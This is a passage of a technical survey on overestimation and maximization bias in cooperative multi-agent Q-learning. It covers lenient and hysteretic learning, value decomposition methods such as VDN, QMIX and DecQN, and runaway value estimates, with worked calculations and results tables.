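| β/α | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (distributed) | 11 | 14 | 5 | b |
| 0.01 | 10.49 | 12.88 | 4.90 | b |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 6.13 | 4.17 | a |
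| 0.3 | 1.25 | 2.05 | 3.13 | c |
| 1 (ordinary) | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | c |

Agents that are too optimistic choose the action with the lucky payoff, but with too little optimism, relative overgeneralization returns. At a ratio of 0.1 the greedy action is right, although the value of a is still well below the 11 that the agents could earn. The best ratio depends on the rewards and on how much the teammates explore. Matignon and colleagues warn that β has to suit the exploration strategy.

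Lenient learning reduces an agent's optimism during training (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013, extending their 2006 paper). In a common form of the method, each action has a temperature T, which falls each time the agent takes that action. The agent ignores a downward update with probability 1 − exp(−KT), for a constant K. With K = 2 and T falling by 5% per visit from a starting value of 1, the agent ignores 86% of downward updates at first and 14% after 50 visits. On average this has the same effect as raising β/α gradually towards 1. It works if the teammates have settled on their part of the best joint action before the leniency runs out.

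*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) compared these methods over 10,000 runs per game, tuning each method for each game. The table gives the share of runs that found the best joint action in the climbing game.

| Payoffs | Ordinary | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One random | 18% | 28% | 75% | 99% |
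| All random | 18% | 39% | 26% | 90% |

The average payoffs are the same in all three versions, so randomness alone causes the drop in success for distributed and hysteretic learning. Optimism can even make a learner do worse than ordinary Q-learning. In a longer game with random transitions, lenient learning succeeded in 73% of runs, ordinary Q-learning in 53%, hysteretic learning in 27% and distributed learning in 23%.

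### Weighted double deep Q-learning

Optimism about teammates leaves the ordinary maximization bias in place. Zheng, Hao and Zhang (2018), in *Weighted Double Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Cooperative Environments*, tried to deal with both problems at once in a method called WDDQN. It trains two value networks, U and V. When U chooses the next action a*, the learning target contains

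w Q_U(s′, a*) + (1 − w) Q_V(s′, a*).

When network U chooses an action, its own estimate of that action's value tends to be too high and network V's tends to be too low, so a weighted average of the two, with a weight w between 0 and 1, can balance the errors. The networks swap roles at random during training.

A third network predicts the immediate reward. It learns from the average of the stored rewards for each state and action, and early in training the method often skips averages below the network's current prediction. Because this leniency applies to averages, a single lucky reward has little effect. The method also replays experiences near the end of an episode more often, because errors in their values spread backwards to earlier steps.

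The main test was a grid world in which two agents had to enter a goal together. Goal G always gave a reward of 80, while goal S gave 100 with probability 0.4 and 10 otherwise, an average of 46. A learner that kept track of only the highest reward would value S at 100 and choose it. WDDQN was more likely to reach the optimal average reward of 80, while lenient Q-learning tended towards 46. Both did better than double DQN, a deep version of Double Q-learning.

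Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method in a version of the game with fixed rewards. With only the two weighted networks, the agents failed to learn to cooperate. Adding the lenient reward network led them to the best goal, and the replay schedule made learning faster. So correcting the maximization bias was not enough, and most of the gain probably came from the treatment of rewards. The researchers plotted rewards in this game but not how accurate the values were, so the size of any remaining bias is unknown.

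The timing of the correction may also matter. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting with ordinary Q-learning and switching to double Q-learning once the agents have learned to cooperate. A possible reason is that early overestimation works like optimism and keeps agents trying actions that earned low rewards because of what their teammates did.

### Averaging over chance but not over teammates

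Later work has tried to keep teammates' policies fixed while an agent learns. In an algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel, which *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) analyses, agents keep their policies fixed for long phases and update them only between phases. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *MA2QL*, let agents take turns to learn. They proved that the team then approaches a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone, and their method consistently beat independent Q-learning. But that equilibrium may not be the best joint policy, since both agents playing b is also a Nash equilibrium in the climbing game. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the guarantee also requires each agent to collect a new replay buffer at every turn, which takes a lot of data.

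*Best Possible Q-Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2023) separates the effect of chance from the effect of teammates' actions more directly. Each agent first estimates an action's average return while its teammates' policies stay fixed, then takes the maximum of these averages over different teammate policies. In the climbing game with one random payoff, b averages −30, 7 or 6, depending on the teammate's action. Its value is therefore 7 instead of 14, and the agent prefers a, whose value is 11. The agents learn the optimal joint policy even when rewards and transitions are random, provided that the averages are exact, every teammate policy keeps recurring, and only one joint policy is optimal.

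The averages are noisy in practice, so taking the maximum over them brings back the bias the method was meant to avoid. With neural networks, Jiang and Lu therefore let estimates fall as well as rise, but multiply downward corrections by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In a three-agent movement task, λ = 0 caused severe overestimation and ruined performance. The best solution in this task scored about 100 points, and an inferior one scored about 30. With λ = 0.01, more than four of eight runs escaped the inferior solution at every noise level, while independent Q-learning never did. More complex tasks needed a larger λ, and at λ = 1 the method is ordinary independent Q-learning.

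The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state. According to Amato, no known multi-agent algorithm is guaranteed to reach a global optimum when agents see only part of it. All these learners also have to infer their teammates' actions from rewards, whereas value decomposition can use the recorded actions during training.

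## When splitting the team value lowers the bias and when it raises it

Value decomposition fits all the agents' utilities together. Two theorems reach opposite conclusions about how this affects the maximization bias, and both are right because they combine the utilities differently. Ireland and Montana (2024), in *REValueD*, average the utilities and prove that decomposition gives the learning target a lower bias than a joint table does. Fu and colleagues add the utilities and prove that the bias of a decomposed value grows at least in proportion to the number of agents, while a joint table's bias levels off under the same kind of error. Both theorems fix the error of a single utility in advance.

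Suppose that two robots have two actions each, that every true value is 0, and that every estimated utility is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. As in the earlier example of two routes to a shelf, the higher of one robot's two utilities is on average 0.5 too high. If the team value is the mean of the robots' utilities, its bias is 0.5, and if it is their sum, the bias is 1. If a joint table instead has errors of the same kind in its four entries, its highest entry is +1 unless all four errors are −1, so its bias is 0.875. The mean has a lower bias than the table and the sum has a higher one, even though the mean and the sum use the same utilities and lead to the same greedy joint action.

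### Averaging the utilities

Ireland and Montana analysed a method called DecQN, short for decoupled Q-networks. It comes from Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, who controlled a single simulated robot as if each of its motors were an agent in a team. The action value is the mean of one utility per motor:

Q(s, u) = [U₁(s, u₁) + … + Uₙ(s, uₙ)] / n,

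where uᵢ is the command to motor i. As with VDN, the best joint command consists of each motor's own highest-utility command. Unlike a warehouse robot's utility, each of these utilities depends on the full state.

To compare the mean with a joint table, Ireland and Montana assumed that the errors in both the utilities and the table's entries are independent and uniform between −e and e. Their calculation also requires all true values to be equal. Each motor's highest utility is then too high by e(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, and so is the mean over the n motors. The table's bias is e(mⁿ − 1)/(mⁿ + 1). Since (k − 1)/(k + 1) increases with k, the mean can never have the larger bias. This also holds if the motors have different numbers of commands. The fraction is concave in k, so its average over the motors is at most its value at the average number of commands, and that average cannot exceed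 the product of the numbers.

The theorem has a second half, which is that decomposition raises the variance of the target. The largest of k uniform errors has variance

4e²k / ((k + 1)²(k + 2)),

which falls roughly as 1/k². Averaging over n motors divides the variance by n, but going from m entries to mⁿ reduces it far more. With five agents and five actions, the highest estimate has a standard deviation of 0.13e for the mean and only 0.0006e for the table.

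This gap is so large because the largest of 3,125 uniform errors is nearly always just below e, so the table's target is wrong by almost the same amount every time. If every utility and table entry instead had a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the highest estimate would be about 0.30σ for the mean and 0.32σ for the table. The mean would then have both lower bias and slightly lower variance, so the second half of the theorem depends on the shape of the error distribution.

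### Adding the utilities

The theorem of Fu and colleagues covers any linear mixing function in which agent i's utility has a weight gᵢ of at least zero. As in the earlier result for a plain sum, each agent's true utilities are equal and its errors are independent and uniform. The team's target is then too high by γ times the weighted sum of the agents' separate biases. Each of those biases is e(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is positive, so replacing every weight with the smallest one, g, can only make the total smaller. Hence

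bias of the target ≥ γ g e n (m − 1)/(m + 1).

Correlation between the agents' errors doesn't change the result, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. In VDN every weight is 1, and the two sides are equal. The bias doubles when the number of agents doubles, but rises by only 23% when each agent has ten actions instead of five. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a sum of utilities with e = 1.

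Ireland and Montana reached a matching result in an appendix, showing that the sum's bias is at least as high as the joint table's for any number of agents. The proof is short for three or more agents. The fraction (m − 1)/(m + 1) is at least 1/3 for any agent with at least two actions, so three or more agents have a total bias of at least e, and a table's bias is always below e.

The table below applies these formulas to five agents with five actions each, leaving out the discount factor.

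| Team value | Bias | Standard deviation of the highest estimate | Standard deviation of the error in one joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of utilities | 0.67e | 0.13e | 0.26e |
| Joint table | 1.00e | 0.0006e | 0.58e |
| Sum of utilities | 3.33e | 0.63e | 1.29e |

The last column shows why the comparison is uneven. For any one joint action, the sum is five times as noisy as the mean, because the mean divides everything by five. Yet the two can represent exactly the same team values. If the true value of a joint action is 10, five equal utilities would each be 2 in a sum and 10 in a mean. An error of e = 1 is then half of each utility in the sum, but a tenth of each utility in the mean. Neither theorem addresses whether training produces equal errors in both, which depends on the networks and optimizers.

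### Equal errors in every joint action

A worked example can compare the methods on equal terms by assuming that all true values are equal and that the error in every joint value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, regardless of how the team stores its values.

In a joint table for five robots, the 3,125 errors are independent, and the largest averages about 3.55σ. In a sum, five independent utility errors have to add up to a variance of σ², so each has a variance of σ²/5 and a standard deviation of σ/√5. The largest of five standard Gaussian errors averages 1.163. The bias of the sum is therefore

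5 × 1.163 × σ/√5 = 2.60σ,

about 27% below the table's. The mean gives the same 2.60σ, since its utilities and their errors are both five times as large.

With uniform errors of equal variance, the order appears to reverse because the two methods' errors are distributed differently. The bias would be 1.73σ for the table and 2.58σ for the sum, but a single uniform error cannot exceed 1.73σ, while a sum of five can reach 3.87σ. If the table's entries had independent errors distributed like that sum, the table's bias would be about 3.13σ, higher than the sum's.

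When the distributions match, the decomposed value has a lower or equal bias. Suppose the utility errors are independent and the team value never falls when a utility rises, as in VDN and QMIX. If one joint estimate is below some number x, its utilities are probably low. Other joint actions share some of those utilities, so their estimates are more likely to be below x too. By Harris's inequality, the probability that all the estimates are below x is at least as high as it would be if they were independent, so their maximum tends to be lower.

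For the two robots at the start of this section, the error in the sum is −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The maximum of four independent table entries with the same error distribution would have a bias of 1.36, compared with 1 for the sum.

### Many samples for each utility

Assuming equal errors still favors the joint table, which needs much more data to make its errors that small. Suppose the five robots try each of the 3,125 joint actions once, and each observed return has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The table stores these returns unchanged, so its bias is again 3.55σ.

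An additive fit can combine them. Let ȳ be the average of all 3,125 returns, and ȳᵢ(a) the average of the 625 returns from trials in which robot i took action a. The sum of utilities that fits the returns best by least squares is

Q̂(u) = ȳ + [ȳ₁(u₁) − ȳ] + … + [ȳ₅(u₅) − ȳ].

Each average over 625 returns has a standard deviation of σ/√625 = 0.04σ, so the highest of one robot's five averages is too high by 1.163 × 0.04σ = 0.0465σ on average. Because ȳ is unbiased, the total bias for the five robots is 5 × 0.0465σ = 0.23σ, about a fifteenth of the table's bias.

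Most of this improvement comes from pooling the samples. The 25 utilities have 21 free parameters, since adding a constant to all of one robot's utilities and subtracting it from all of another's leaves the total unchanged. Fitting 21 parameters to 3,125 returns leaves an error of √(21/3125) σ = 0.082σ in each joint value, about a twelfth of the error in the table. Joint actions also share some of their errors, which reduces the bias by a further factor of only about 1.25.

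The same calculation works for the earlier example of 100,000 samples with a standard deviation of 10, spread evenly over the joint actions.

| Robots (5 actions each) | Bias of a joint table | Bias of an additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 0.41 |
| 10 | most entries have no samples | about 0.82 |

Each robot tries each of its own actions about 20,000 times, regardless of how many teammates it has. The error in its utility therefore stays the same as the team grows, and the bias of the summed utilities grows in proportion to the number of robots, as in the theorem of Fu and colleagues. With the same fixed amount of data, the joint table's bias grows much faster.

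The advantage from pooling assumes that the true values are additive. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions that guarantee this. The state must contain one part for each agent, perhaps hidden, that changes only in response to that agent's actions. The reward must be a sum over these parts, and each agent must choose its action from its own part alone. Robots working in separate halves of a warehouse would satisfy these conditions, but robots that block each other's way would not. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the paper also constructs an example that violates all of them and still has additive values. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses causal inference to study the same question,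 for data in which no unobserved factor influences both the actions and their results.

### When the sum cannot fit the values

If the values are not additive, an additive fit has an error that more data cannot remove. In the crate game, the payoffs are 0, 1, 1 and 8, and the best additive fit when each is sampled equally often is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN learned values close to these. Each fitted value is off by 1.5, and the highest is too low, so the error here counteracts the maximization bias.

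With few samples, the additive fit can still be more accurate than the table despite such a misfit. Suppose the crate payoffs are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10, and the robots sample each joint action N times. The table's mean squared error is 100/N. The additive fit has only three free numbers for four cells, so its error is 75/N from noise plus 1.5² = 2.25 from the misfit. The table becomes more accurate than the additive fit once each joint action has 12 samples, or 48 in all. For five robots with five actions each, the additive fit removes over 99% of the table's noise variance. With a misfit of the same size, the table would need about 140,000 samples in all to match the additive fit's accuracy.

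The misfit at the best joint action also depends on which actions the team tries. Seyde and colleagues trained DecQN on the two-step version of the crate game. Under purely random exploration it learned the wrong values, as VDN had. With ε = 0.5 it solved the game, because its values were accurate near the best joint action. A short calculation is consistent with this. At ε = 0.5 each robot takes its greedy action 75% of the time, so if both already prefer lifting, they lift together in 56% of trials. Weighting the least-squares fit by how often each joint action occurs raises the estimate for lifting together from 6.5 to 7.6, above the safe game's payoff of 7.

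Tang and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulator of patients with sepsis. The learner could give or withhold each of three treatments, making eight combinations, and learned from a fixed set of past episodes. The values were not exactly additive, since antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure. With data from random treatment, the additive method chose better treatments than the ordinary one when there were fewer than 5,000 episodes. The gap then shrank, and with enough data the ordinary method overtook it. One would expect this pattern if the additive method's estimates are less noisy but have an error that more data can't remove. The researchers measured how well the simulated patients did, not how far the estimates were from the true values, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from lower overestimation.

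### Robots with 21 and 38 motors

Ireland and Montana designed REValueD to reduce the variance that their theorem predicts for DecQN. It trains K value networks and averages their utilities when computing the target. According to their second theorem, this averaging divides the variance of the target by K and leaves the bias unchanged.

Their proof, however, averages the critics' separate maxima, while the algorithm averages the critics first and then takes the maximum. The maximum of the averages can never exceed the average of the maxima, so the algorithm should lower the bias as well as the variance. With ten critics whose uniform errors are independent, the bias for five actions would fall from 0.67e to about 0.21e, and the variance would fall by a factor of about five instead of ten. The real effects are probably smaller, because critics that learn from the same data and targets make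 some of the same errors.

REValueD also adds a term to the loss. When one motor receives a bad command, the low return can lower the utilities of good commands sent to the other motors at the same time. The added term holds each utility close to its value in the target network, and does so more strongly when the utility is far from the learning target.

The hardest tests used two simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a humanoid with 21 action dimensions and a dog with 38. Each dimension had three possible commands, so a table of all joint actions would need about ten billion entries for the humanoid and more than 10¹⁸ for the dog. The results table gives average scores out of 1,000 over ten runs. Each ensemble had ten critics.

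| Task | DecQN | DecQN with ensemble | REValueD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, stand | 605 | 833 | 916 |
| Humanoid, walk | 671 | 818 | 874 |
| Humanoid, run | 417 | 478 | 535 |
| Dog, walk | 641 | 820 | 862 |
| Dog, trot | 856 | 878 | 902 |
| Dog, run | 626 | 751 | 821 |

The ensemble improved the score in every task, and the extra loss term improved it further. This doesn't prove that lower variance was the reason, because besides its likely effect on bias, the ensemble changed how the robot explored. During training, the robot followed one randomly chosen critic at each step. Adding more critics didn't always help. In the dog's running task, full REValueD scored 676 with one critic, 835 with fifteen and 823 with twenty. In an easier walking-robot task with six dimensions, three critics did best.

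Ireland and Montana also replaced DecQN's mean with a sum, which generally lowered the scores, probably because of the sum's higher bias, they think. Since the sum and the mean can represent the same values, the difference must come from training. Adam, the optimizer they used, scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so it tends to change the utilities by similar amounts in both versions. In the dog task, the same change in all 38 utilities moves a sum 38 times as far as a mean. Equal errors per utility are therefore a fairly realistic assumption for these networks, but such large jumps could also disrupt learning without any maximization bias. Giving the sum an ensemble helped in a task with two action dimensions and made little difference in the other tasks they tried.

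DecQN also performed worse when each motor had more commands to choose from. In the dog's walking task, it had started to decline at 30 commands per motor, and at 75 it was only beginning to learn. With uniform errors of a fixed size, the bias rises by just 4% between 30 and 75 commands, so the decline is more plausibly due to having too little experience with each command than to taking the maximum over more of them.

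These are single-agent tasks with an action that has many parts, and every utility receives the robot's full state. Seyde and colleagues also tried learned QMIX-style mixing weights, and concluded that access to the state mattered more than a more complex way of combining the utilities. Members of a real team often see only their own surroundings, so that conclusion may not apply to them.

### Weights that the mixing network learns

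The weights are 1/n in DecQN and 1 in VDN, but QMIX learns them, and they can change with the state and with the utilities themselves. Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020), in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, extended the analysis to such networks. They assumed that raising any utility by one unit raises the team value by at least l and at most L. With equal true utilities and uniform errors, they concluded that the bias before discounting satisfies

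l n e (m − 1)/(m + 1) ≤ bias ≤ L n e (m − 1)/(m + 1).

The derivation replaces the agents' true utilities with their highest estimates, one agent at a time. If an agent's highest estimate is too high by M, the team value rises by at least lM and at most LM. Adding these changes over the agents and taking the average gives the two bounds. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, restated the result with one agent's average bias in place of e(m − 1)/(m + 1), so the true utilities no longer have to be equal.

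The argument has a small gap because all of an agent's estimates can be too low at once, which makes M negative and swaps the roles of l and L. With five actions and uniform errors, this happens in 1 of 32 cases, and correcting for it widens each bound by at most 0.005e(L − l) per agent. With two actions, it happens in a quarter of cases, and the correction is 0.083e(L − l). If L is much larger than l, the stated lower bound can fail for some mixing functions. It holds for QMIX because QMIX's mixing network is convex, meaning that its slopes never decrease as the utilities rise.

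Gan and colleagues infer that overestimation is proportional to the number of agents, and therefore worse in teams than for a single agent. That follows only if the slopes and the utility errors stay the same as the team grows. In DecQN the slopes shrink as 1/n, which cancels the growth exactly.

Whether splitting the team value lowers or raises the bias depends on the total of the mixing function's slopes. For five agents with five actions each, uniform errors of the same size and a linear mixing function, the decomposed value has a lower bias than the joint table if the total is below 1.5 and a higher bias if it is above. The total is 1 for DecQN and 5 for VDN. QMIX has no fixed total, because its design puts no upper limit on the slopes.

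## How a mixing network can make estimates grow without limit

The slopes of QMIX's mixing function change during training, so bounds that treat them as fixed can't predict how high its estimates will climb. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, tracked the estimates in a predator-prey game in which three slow predators have to surround one faster prey. Each predator has five actions, so the team has 125 joint actions. The researchers trained the prey to escape before the experiment and kept its policy fixed throughout.

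Over 200,000 training episodes, QMIX's estimates grew without bound and its performance collapsed. Its team values had to be plotted on a logarithmic axis that runs to 100,000, while the estimated and true values for two corrected versions of QMIX in the same game fit on an axis that ends at 70. QMIX's estimates therefore ended up far above anything the predators could earn.

The implementation already used Double DQN, in which the current network chooses the next joint action and the target network estimates its value. This does little to correct errors that both networks share, and the target network is only an older copy of the current one. If both networks estimate every joint action in a state at ten times its true value, the chosen action's estimate will be ten times too high whichever network chooses it.

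### Measuring the bias

For each measurement, Pan and colleagues drew 100 states from the replay buffer and averaged the estimated values there. They also let the team play on from those states, with every agent taking its greedy action, and averaged the discounted returns. That second average is what they call the true value. To compare different methods, they calculated

normalized bias = 100 × (estimated value − true value) / |true value|.

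The true value here is that of the current greedy policy, which may be a poor one. If the estimate is 40 and the greedy team earns 30, the normalized bias is 33%. If the team's play then worsens until it earns 2, the normalized bias rises to 1,900%, although the estimate is still 40. A sharp rise in normalized bias can therefore reflect rising estimates, worsening play or both. The researchers also plotted QMIX's estimates separately, and those plots show that the estimates themselves clearly exploded.

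The measure also does not distinguish between sources of error, such as maximization bias, old data in the buffer and a mixing function that cannot fit the true values. Since the team only plays its greedy joint action, the returns don't show whether another joint action would have earned more.

Yang and colleagues also compared estimated values with true ones, which they calculated by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each sampled state. If those rewards came from stored episodes, they reflect random exploration and older policies. The calculated value would then usually be somewhat lower than the greedy team's true value, making the measured overestimation somewhat larger than the actual overestimation.

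### Six other methods in the same game

Pan and colleagues measured the bias of several methods in predator-prey, including MADDPG and two versions of Weighted QMIX. Weighted QMIX gives some training examples more weight than others. MADDPG is an actor-critic method in which separate networks choose the agents' actions and another network estimates the value of the joint action without splitting it into utilities.

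| Method | How it estimates the team value | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Learned monotonic mixing network | Large and growing rapidly |
| Weighted QMIX (two versions) | The same, with unequal weights on the training data | Large and growing rapidly |
| VDN | Sum of utilities | Large, but growing more slowly late in training |
| QTRAN | Decomposition that approximates IGM through extra terms in the loss | Large |
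| QPLEX | Mixing network that can represent any team value satisfying IGM | Large |
| MADDPG | One undivided network for the state and joint action | Too high, although its estimates and returns were the lowest |

VDN is the most useful comparison because its slopes are always 1. It also overestimated, so a large bias doesn't require variable slopes, but its estimates didn't grow as rapidly as QMIX's. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because VDN refreshed its target network every 200 episodes and QMIX every 800. QMIX needed the longer interval because it failed to learn in these games with the usual one. Refreshing less often should normally slow runaway growth, though, so this difference probably doesn't explain why QMIX's estimates grew faster.

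MADDPG's result is weaker evidence of how decomposition affects the bias. Its learning target uses the actions its policy networks choose, whereas Q-learning would search for a maximum over joint actions. MADDPG also learned more slowly, and a team that collects less reward has lower true values.

### Why the growth does not level off

A constant bias b per backup adds up to γb/(1 − γ), which is large at γ = 0.99 but finite. Estimates can grow without limit only if the bias grows with them.

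Suppose that every backup adds a fraction c of the current estimate V. Leaving out rewards, one round of updates replaces V with γ(1 + c)V, which is larger than V if

c > 1/γ − 1.

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is only 1.01%. The predator-prey experiment refreshed QMIX's target network 250 times. If each refresh completed a round of updates with c at 5%, an estimate would grow to about 16,000 times its starting value.

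A mixing network can create a bias of this kind because it multiplies errors in the utilities by its slopes. If the slopes rise along with the estimates, the bias in the learning target rises too. QMIX's mixing network has one hidden layer, and hidden unit j receives the input

zⱼ = w₁ⱼQ₁ + … + wₙⱼQₙ + bⱼ.

The team value is a sum of the hidden units' outputs with weights vⱼ, plus one more number that depends on the state. Here bⱼ and that last number are offsets, which the machine-learning literature usually calls biases. The hidden units use the exponential linear function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns a negative input z into exp(z) − 1. The slope for agent i is therefore

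∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ wᵢⱼ min(1, exp(zⱼ)).

Yang and colleagues use this structure to show that the slopes never fall when a utility rises. If some hidden unit has a negative input, a higher utility moves that input towards zero and makes the slope steeper. Once all the inputs are positive, the slope stays at Σⱼ vⱼwᵢⱼ however high the utilities go, so it can grow without limit only if the weights grow too.

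The mixing network's weights grow if the learning targets keep rising. When a target is above the current estimate, gradient descent raises the estimate by adjusting the utilities, the offsets and the weights. The slope of the team value with respect to a utility contains a product of weights from two layers, so doubling every weight quadruples the slope's upper limit. With 32 hidden units, as in the predator-prey experiment, that limit is 32 if every weight is 1 and 128 if every weight is 2.

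So higher utilities and weights make the slopes steeper, steeper slopes enlarge the errors in the learning target, and fitting the higher target raises the utilities and weights again. Pan and colleagues recorded all of these quantities increasing during training. They plotted the average utilities on a linear axis ending at 70 and the average slopes on a logarithmic axis ending at 1,000, which suggests that most of the growth happened in the mixing network. The bounds of Gan and colleagues assume that no slope exceeds some number L. This can be true at any one moment of training, but if L keeps rising, the bounds give no useful limit on the final bias.

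These recordings show that the quantities rose together, but not which one started the rise. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to interrupt the loop at different points.

### Holding down the utilities or the slopes

The first attempt to reduce this overestimation applied clipped double estimates, a technique from single-agent learning, to the utilities. The technique uses the lower of two estimates in the learning target, and here the two came from the current network and the target network. The utilities then rose more slowly, but the slopes kept increasing and the team value still became far too high. Clipping the team value instead led to even higher estimates.

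The choice of networks may partly explain why clipping has so little effect. Clipping takes the lower of two networks' estimates. While estimates are rising, the lower one usually comes from the older copy, which the ordinary learning target already uses.

They also tried penalising the slopes by adding λ(∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ)² to the loss. With a tuned λ, this prevented very large slopes early in training, but the utilities grew larger instead and the team value was again much too high. A network can reach a team value of 100 with a slope of 10 and a utility of 10, or with a slope of 1 and a utility of 100. If the target is 100, the penalty favours the second solution but doesn't make the target more accurate.

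Combining clipped utilities with the slope penalty also failed, possibly because the offsets can also raise the team value and neither correction limits them directly. A general penalty on the size of all network parameters didn't prevent the collapse either. RES, the researchers' own method, which pulls the team value towards returns the team has received, did stop the explosion.

### What one gradient step does to an error

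Yang and colleagues calculated how an error in the learning target passes into the team value. Suppose that the current team value is correct but the target is too high by D, and write gᵢ for the slope ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ. The loss is (y − Q_tot)², and its derivative with respect to utility i is −2Dgᵢ. A gradient step with learning rate α therefore raises that utility by

ΔQᵢ = 2αDgᵢ.

To first order, each utility's change raises the team value by gᵢ times as much. Adding up over the agents gives

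ΔQ_tot = g₁ΔQ₁ + … + gₙΔQₙ = 2αD (g₁² + … + gₙ²).

The slopes are squared because the mixing network uses them twice, first to pass the error back to the utilities and then to turn the new utilities into a team value. With three agents, α = 0.01 and all slopes equal to 1, the team value rises by 0.06D. If the slopes are 10, it rises by 6D.

In the second case the step is also far too large for stable learning. The target was D above the old estimate, so the new estimate overshoots the target by 5D. If the target and the slopes stay the same, the next step moves the estimate down by 30D, to 25D below the target, and the distance from the target keeps growing fivefold with every step. For three agents with equal slopes and α = 0.01, this growing oscillation begins once the slopes exceed about 5.8. It would also happen with a target that was too low, or with a correct target and a wrong starting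 estimate, so it is not specifically a cause of overestimation.

With smaller slopes, the formula describes how fast the error enters the estimate. If training continues long enough with the same target, the team value ends up D too high, whether the first step covered 6% or 60% of the distance. Steeper slopes also raise the final error, because they increase D. With equal slopes g and an average maximization bias of b in each agent's utilities, the target of a linear mixing function is too high by γgnb, and the first step adds 2αγg³n²b to the team value. Doubling all the slopes, in both the target network and the current one, makes that first increase eight times as large.

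The calculation treats each utility as a number that training can change directly, but training actually changes a neural network's parameters, so an update for one observation also affects the utilities for others. Pan and colleagues also used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones. Consistently larger gradients therefore don't produce proportionally larger steps, and the effect of a steep slope is probably closer to proportional to the slope than to its square.

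### DEMAR: two ensembles and a penalty

Based on this analysis, Yang and colleagues designed DEMAR, which lowers the learning target and restrains the mixing network that fits it. Each agent can have K utility networks, and the team can have H mixing networks. To compute a target, the algorithm draws a random subset of each. For each of an agent's actions, it takes the lowest utility given by the selected utility networks, then picks the action whose lowest utility is highest. Each selected mixing network combines the resulting utilities into a team value, and the lowest team value goes into the target.

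Taking the lowest of several estimates replaces an upward bias with a downward one, and a larger subset makes the downward bias stronger. The lowest of four independent errors, each uniform between −e and e, is −0.6e on average. The effect should be weaker in DEMAR, because its mixing networks all receive the same utilities and learn from the same target.

The penalty in DEMAR's loss is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and offsets in the mixing network. Small weights limit the slopes, since no slope can exceed Σⱼ vⱼwᵢⱼ. Yang and colleagues also penalize the offsets because the network could otherwise raise them to fit a target that is too high.

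They first tested DEMAR in three games from the same set of particle environments as Pan's predator-prey. QMIX overestimated severely and failed in all three. Each of four rival corrections failed in at least one game, while DEMAR learned stably in all of them. The overestimation was worst in the game with the smallest team, in which two agents try to reach one of two landmarks and an opponent doesn't know which one they want. That team has 25 joint actions, while the four-agent team in another game has 625. The games differ in many other ways, but the result counts against the idea that the number of joint actions is the main cause of runaway estimates.

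For tests in StarCraft II, the researchers added a random number between 0 and 0.02 to every feature of the observations and the state. This small amount of noise caused severe overestimation and unstable learning in QMIX on all four maps. DEMAR remained stable on all of them, but none of the four methods compared with it did. The noise entered both the agents' networks and the hypernetworks, which compute the mixing weights from the state. It may therefore have disturbed both the utilities and the slopes, but the experiment did not test the two effects separately.

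In a battle of five marines against six, removing either the ensemble or the penalty from DEMAR brought the severe overestimation back, and only the full method learned stably. The ensemble in that battle consisted only of mixing networks, because K, the number of utility networks per agent, was 1. K was 1 in six of the seven main tasks, so most of DEMAR's results come from a single ensemble and the penalty. The researchers used an ensemble of utility networks only in the landmark game, with ten networks per agent.

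It is not obvious why this combination worked when Pan and colleagues' combination of clipped utilities and a slope penalty failed. One explanation may be that DEMAR's penalty covers the offsets. Another may be that its minimum compares separate mixing networks instead of two versions of one network. Yang and colleagues' experiments offer some support for the second explanation. A rival method that took the lower team value from two mixing networks, with no penalty, kept the estimates under control in predator-prey, where clipping with an older copy had failed, but it was not enough in the landmark game.

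DEMAR has five settings to tune for each task. In the landmark game, a penalty that was too weak left severe overestimation, and one that was too strong lowered the team's performance. DEMAR's final estimates were closer to the true values than QMIX's, but Yang and colleagues don't prove that any choice of settings will keep the estimates from growing.

### Growth with a plain sum and perfect data

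VDN's slopes never change, so its estimates cannot grow through the loop in QMIX's mixing network. VDN's estimates can still grow without limit, even if the data contain no noise. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* for fitted Q-iteration, a simplified form of training that computes learning targets for a whole dataset from the current estimates, fits new utilities to those targets by least squares, and repeats.

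The example has two states and two agents, each with two actions. In the first state, the agents receive no reward and never leave. The second state works as follows.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | Reward 1, stay | Reward 0, stay |
| Agent 1: action 2 | Reward 0, stay | Reward 0, move to the first state |

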